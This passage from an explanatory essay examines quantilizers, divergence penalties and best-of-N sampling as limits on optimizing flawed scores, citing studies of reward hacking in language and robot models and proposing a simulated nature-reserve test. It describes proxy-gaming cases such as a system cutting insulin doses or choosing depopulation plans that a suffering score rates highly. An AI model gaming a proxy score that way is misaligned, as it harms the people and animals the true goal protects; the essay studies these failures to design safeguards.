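| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on situations and actions (χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

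Pure maximization did worse than the base policy on every task. The last column compares how often a system reaches each situation and takes each action there with how often the base policy does so, and it uses a measure called χ² divergence, which punishes large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does. (For the chatbot, which gives a single reply, the two columns differ only in the measure.)

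The diabetes task shows why it matters what situations a system's actions lead to. A system can save money by giving slightly less insulin each time. Every dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Similarly, clearing one parcel at a time can look normal at each step while a whole region is cleared.

These results are more encouraging than Carey's, because the systems in the last column beat the base policy on every task. The KL penalty on actions didn't really improve on the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes tasks. However, Laidlaw and colleagues tried many penalty strengths and reported each method's best result, judged by the true reward. A designer who can't see the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. The experiments show that a good strength existed, and that χ² penalties worked over a fairly wide range.

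Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a result that carries over to a quantilizer's single draw. Let r be the correlation between the score and the total value across human practice, where 1 means that they always rise and fall together. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely, so its χ² divergence from human practice is at most 1/q − 1. Their theorem then gives:

gain in total value ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × (1/q − 1)))

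Both gains are measured relative to imitation, in standard deviations, a measure of how much human actions typically vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the guaranteed gains are as follows.

| q | r = 0.9 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.40 | +0.12 | −0.14 |
| 20% | +0.59 | −0.04 | −0.7 |
| 10% | +0.50 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| 1% | −1.9 | −6.3 | −11.9 |

When the correlation r is below about 0.6, no value of q guarantees an improvement. Even an r of 0.9 supports only mild selection, with q above roughly 4%. These figures are for the worst case, and the actual result could be much better.

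### Taking the best of N samples

Most evidence about stricter selection comes from language models. In best-of-N sampling, a system samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that any action a appears among the N samples is at most N × D(a), so best-of-N has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

The two methods still select plans with different probabilities. In the reserve, the quantilizer selects sterilization 1% of the time, the fox vaccine 39% and the deer contraceptives 60%. With the best of ten plans, these figures become about 1%, 33% and 32%. The other 35% of the time, none of the ten plans comes from the top tenth, so the system selects a lower-ranked one. Best-of-N is therefore close to a quantilizer but has a less sharp cutoff, and experiments that raise N are a reasonable guide to what happens as q shrinks.

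*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection tightens: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Quality rises and then falls for the reserve, but falls from the start for the insect score that favours paving meadows.

Quality can start to fall quite early as selection gets stricter. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which 25% of the human ratings behind the score contained errors, about the rate at which real raters disagree. Results got worse once N exceeded 16, which corresponds to a q of about 6%.

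In other experiments the decline came much later or not at all. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, had a computer choose among N short random programs, using a score based on superficial features. The chosen program's true quality peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, slightly above the 0.08 from random choice. Using a score based on running the programs raised quality to 0.83. When they repeated the test with a much larger set of possible programs, quality levelled off instead of collapsing. Their preprint combines toy experiments with a proposed AI training method, so it is weak evidence about larger systems.

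Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an explanation for the rise and fall. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With a few samples, the higher average usually wins. With many samples, the highest score of all probably belongs to a wrong answer. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the wrong answers catch up at roughly:

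N = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²))

If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, this happens at about N = 7. If the spreads differ by only 0.25, it happens at about N = 3,000. A modest error in estimating the spreads could therefore lead a designer to choose a q hundreds of times too small.

Yano and colleagues suggest estimating the two curves from the scores alone by assuming that the group with the higher average contains the right answers. This assumption would be dangerous for a suffering score, since depopulation plans may well have the higher average.

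Researchers have also tried softening the selection by spreading the choice over several high-scoring options. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. With 75 candidate actions, the best settings of the softer rule raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points. A very soft rule lost most of the gain, much as a quantilizer does when q is too large.

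*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still picks the highest-scoring answer but first lowers the scores of unfamiliar ones. In tests on a small language model with up to 512 samples, balancing the score against this penalty worked better than using either alone for most numbers of samples. Designers could combine this with a quantilizer by lowering the scores of plans unlike any in the training data of the model that scores suffering, then drawing at random from the top-scoring share of plans.

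### Why rare, extreme errors matter most

A weak correlation isn't necessarily dangerous. If the score and the total value together follow a bell-shaped distribution with a correlation of 0.5, selecting the top 1% by score raises the total value by about 1.3 standard deviations. The worst case for the same correlation and q was a loss of 11.9. Reddy M and Karmakar similarly note that when errors are bell-shaped, stricter best-of-N selection brings diminishing gains but never a decline.

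*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) examines what happens when selection, like a quantilizer's, is limited to a smaller and smaller top-scoring share of all possibilities. The result depends on whether extreme scoring errors are more or less common than extreme true values. If extreme true values are more common, the top-scoring options are mostly very good, and stricter selection helps. If extreme errors are more common, the top-scoring options are mostly those with the largest errors. Stricter selection then becomes useless or harmful, and in some cases the average true value falls without limit.

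Maier and colleagues rely on two mathematical papers that prove this only for particular families of distributions. They argue that developers can't tell in advance which case they are in, because nobody can write down the true goal. They also argue that harmful extremes are a plausible default, and conclude that developers need a fixed limit on how hard they optimize.

A suffering score probably has the dangerous kind of error. An ordinary welfare intervention can do only limited good, because it helps some of the animals with one of their problems. The score's error on a depopulation plan can be much larger, because it can involve everything else in the valley at once. In the reserve, the good actions are worth at most 40, while the score's error on sterilization is 3,000.

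Such errors are also hard to find by checking samples. Without the sterilization plan, the correlation between the score and total value is 1 across the other nine actions. With the plan included, at one decision in a thousand, the correlation across human practice is about −0.77. Designers who reviewed 100 random decisions would miss the plan about 90% of the time. If they missed it, they would conclude that the score was perfect and k was zero, and they would make q as small as possible if they followed the method for choosing q from Carey's guarantee.

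A quantilizer's bound holds however extreme the errors are, because k already includes them. But the bound helps designers only if their estimate of k includes them too. When very rare actions cause most of the harm, an estimate based on a sample of ordinary decisions will usually be too low, which leads designers to choose too small a q.

### A test in a simulated reserve

Experiments with games and chatbots can show that a selection rule resists a flawed score, but they leave out much of what makes ecosystems hard to manage. The researchers defined the true reward themselves, so nobody disagreed about it. Losing a game of pinball doesn't affect the next game, so that experiment doesn't capture permanent losses such as extinction. Carey's players also had little reason to do anything disastrous, unlike landowners who clear forests for a living. We therefore can't apply a value of q from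 these experiments to a real valley.

A simulated reserve would be a fairer test. It could cover several hundred patches of land with plants, insects, voles, owls, foxes and deer, along with droughts and diseases. The suffering score would come from a simpler model that leaves some of these out, such as the owls. Experimenters would hide several versions of the total value from the system, including one that counts animals' pleasure, one that gives great weight to species and one that includes the interests of people nearby.

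The base distribution should come from people who manage land for a living, who would run the reserve for some simulated years with realistic budgets and objections from neighbours. The experimenters would need about 3,000 independent decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an action that managers take one time in a thousand. They could also add harmful actions at a known rate and check how quickly the quantilizer's results get worse as that rate rises.

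The designers would then have to choose q from the managers' records alone, before seeing the total values. Otherwise, the test would repeat the weakness of the correlated-proxies experiments, where the researchers picked the best penalty strength afterwards. The experimenters would compare the chosen q with other values of q, a maximizer, best-of-N and plain imitation. They would run each rule once with separate decisions for each patch and once with a single plan for the whole reserve.

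Average results wouldn't be enough, because a rule can do well on average and still occasionally empty the reserve. As with checking the record of human practice, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, which is feasible only in computer simulation.

Experiments should mainly compare quantilizers with imitation, because Carey's quantilizers easily beat the maximizers but mostly failed to beat the people they learned from. If the q that designers chose in advance did worse than imitation in most of the simulated ecosystems, the proposal would have failed, even if another q would have worked.
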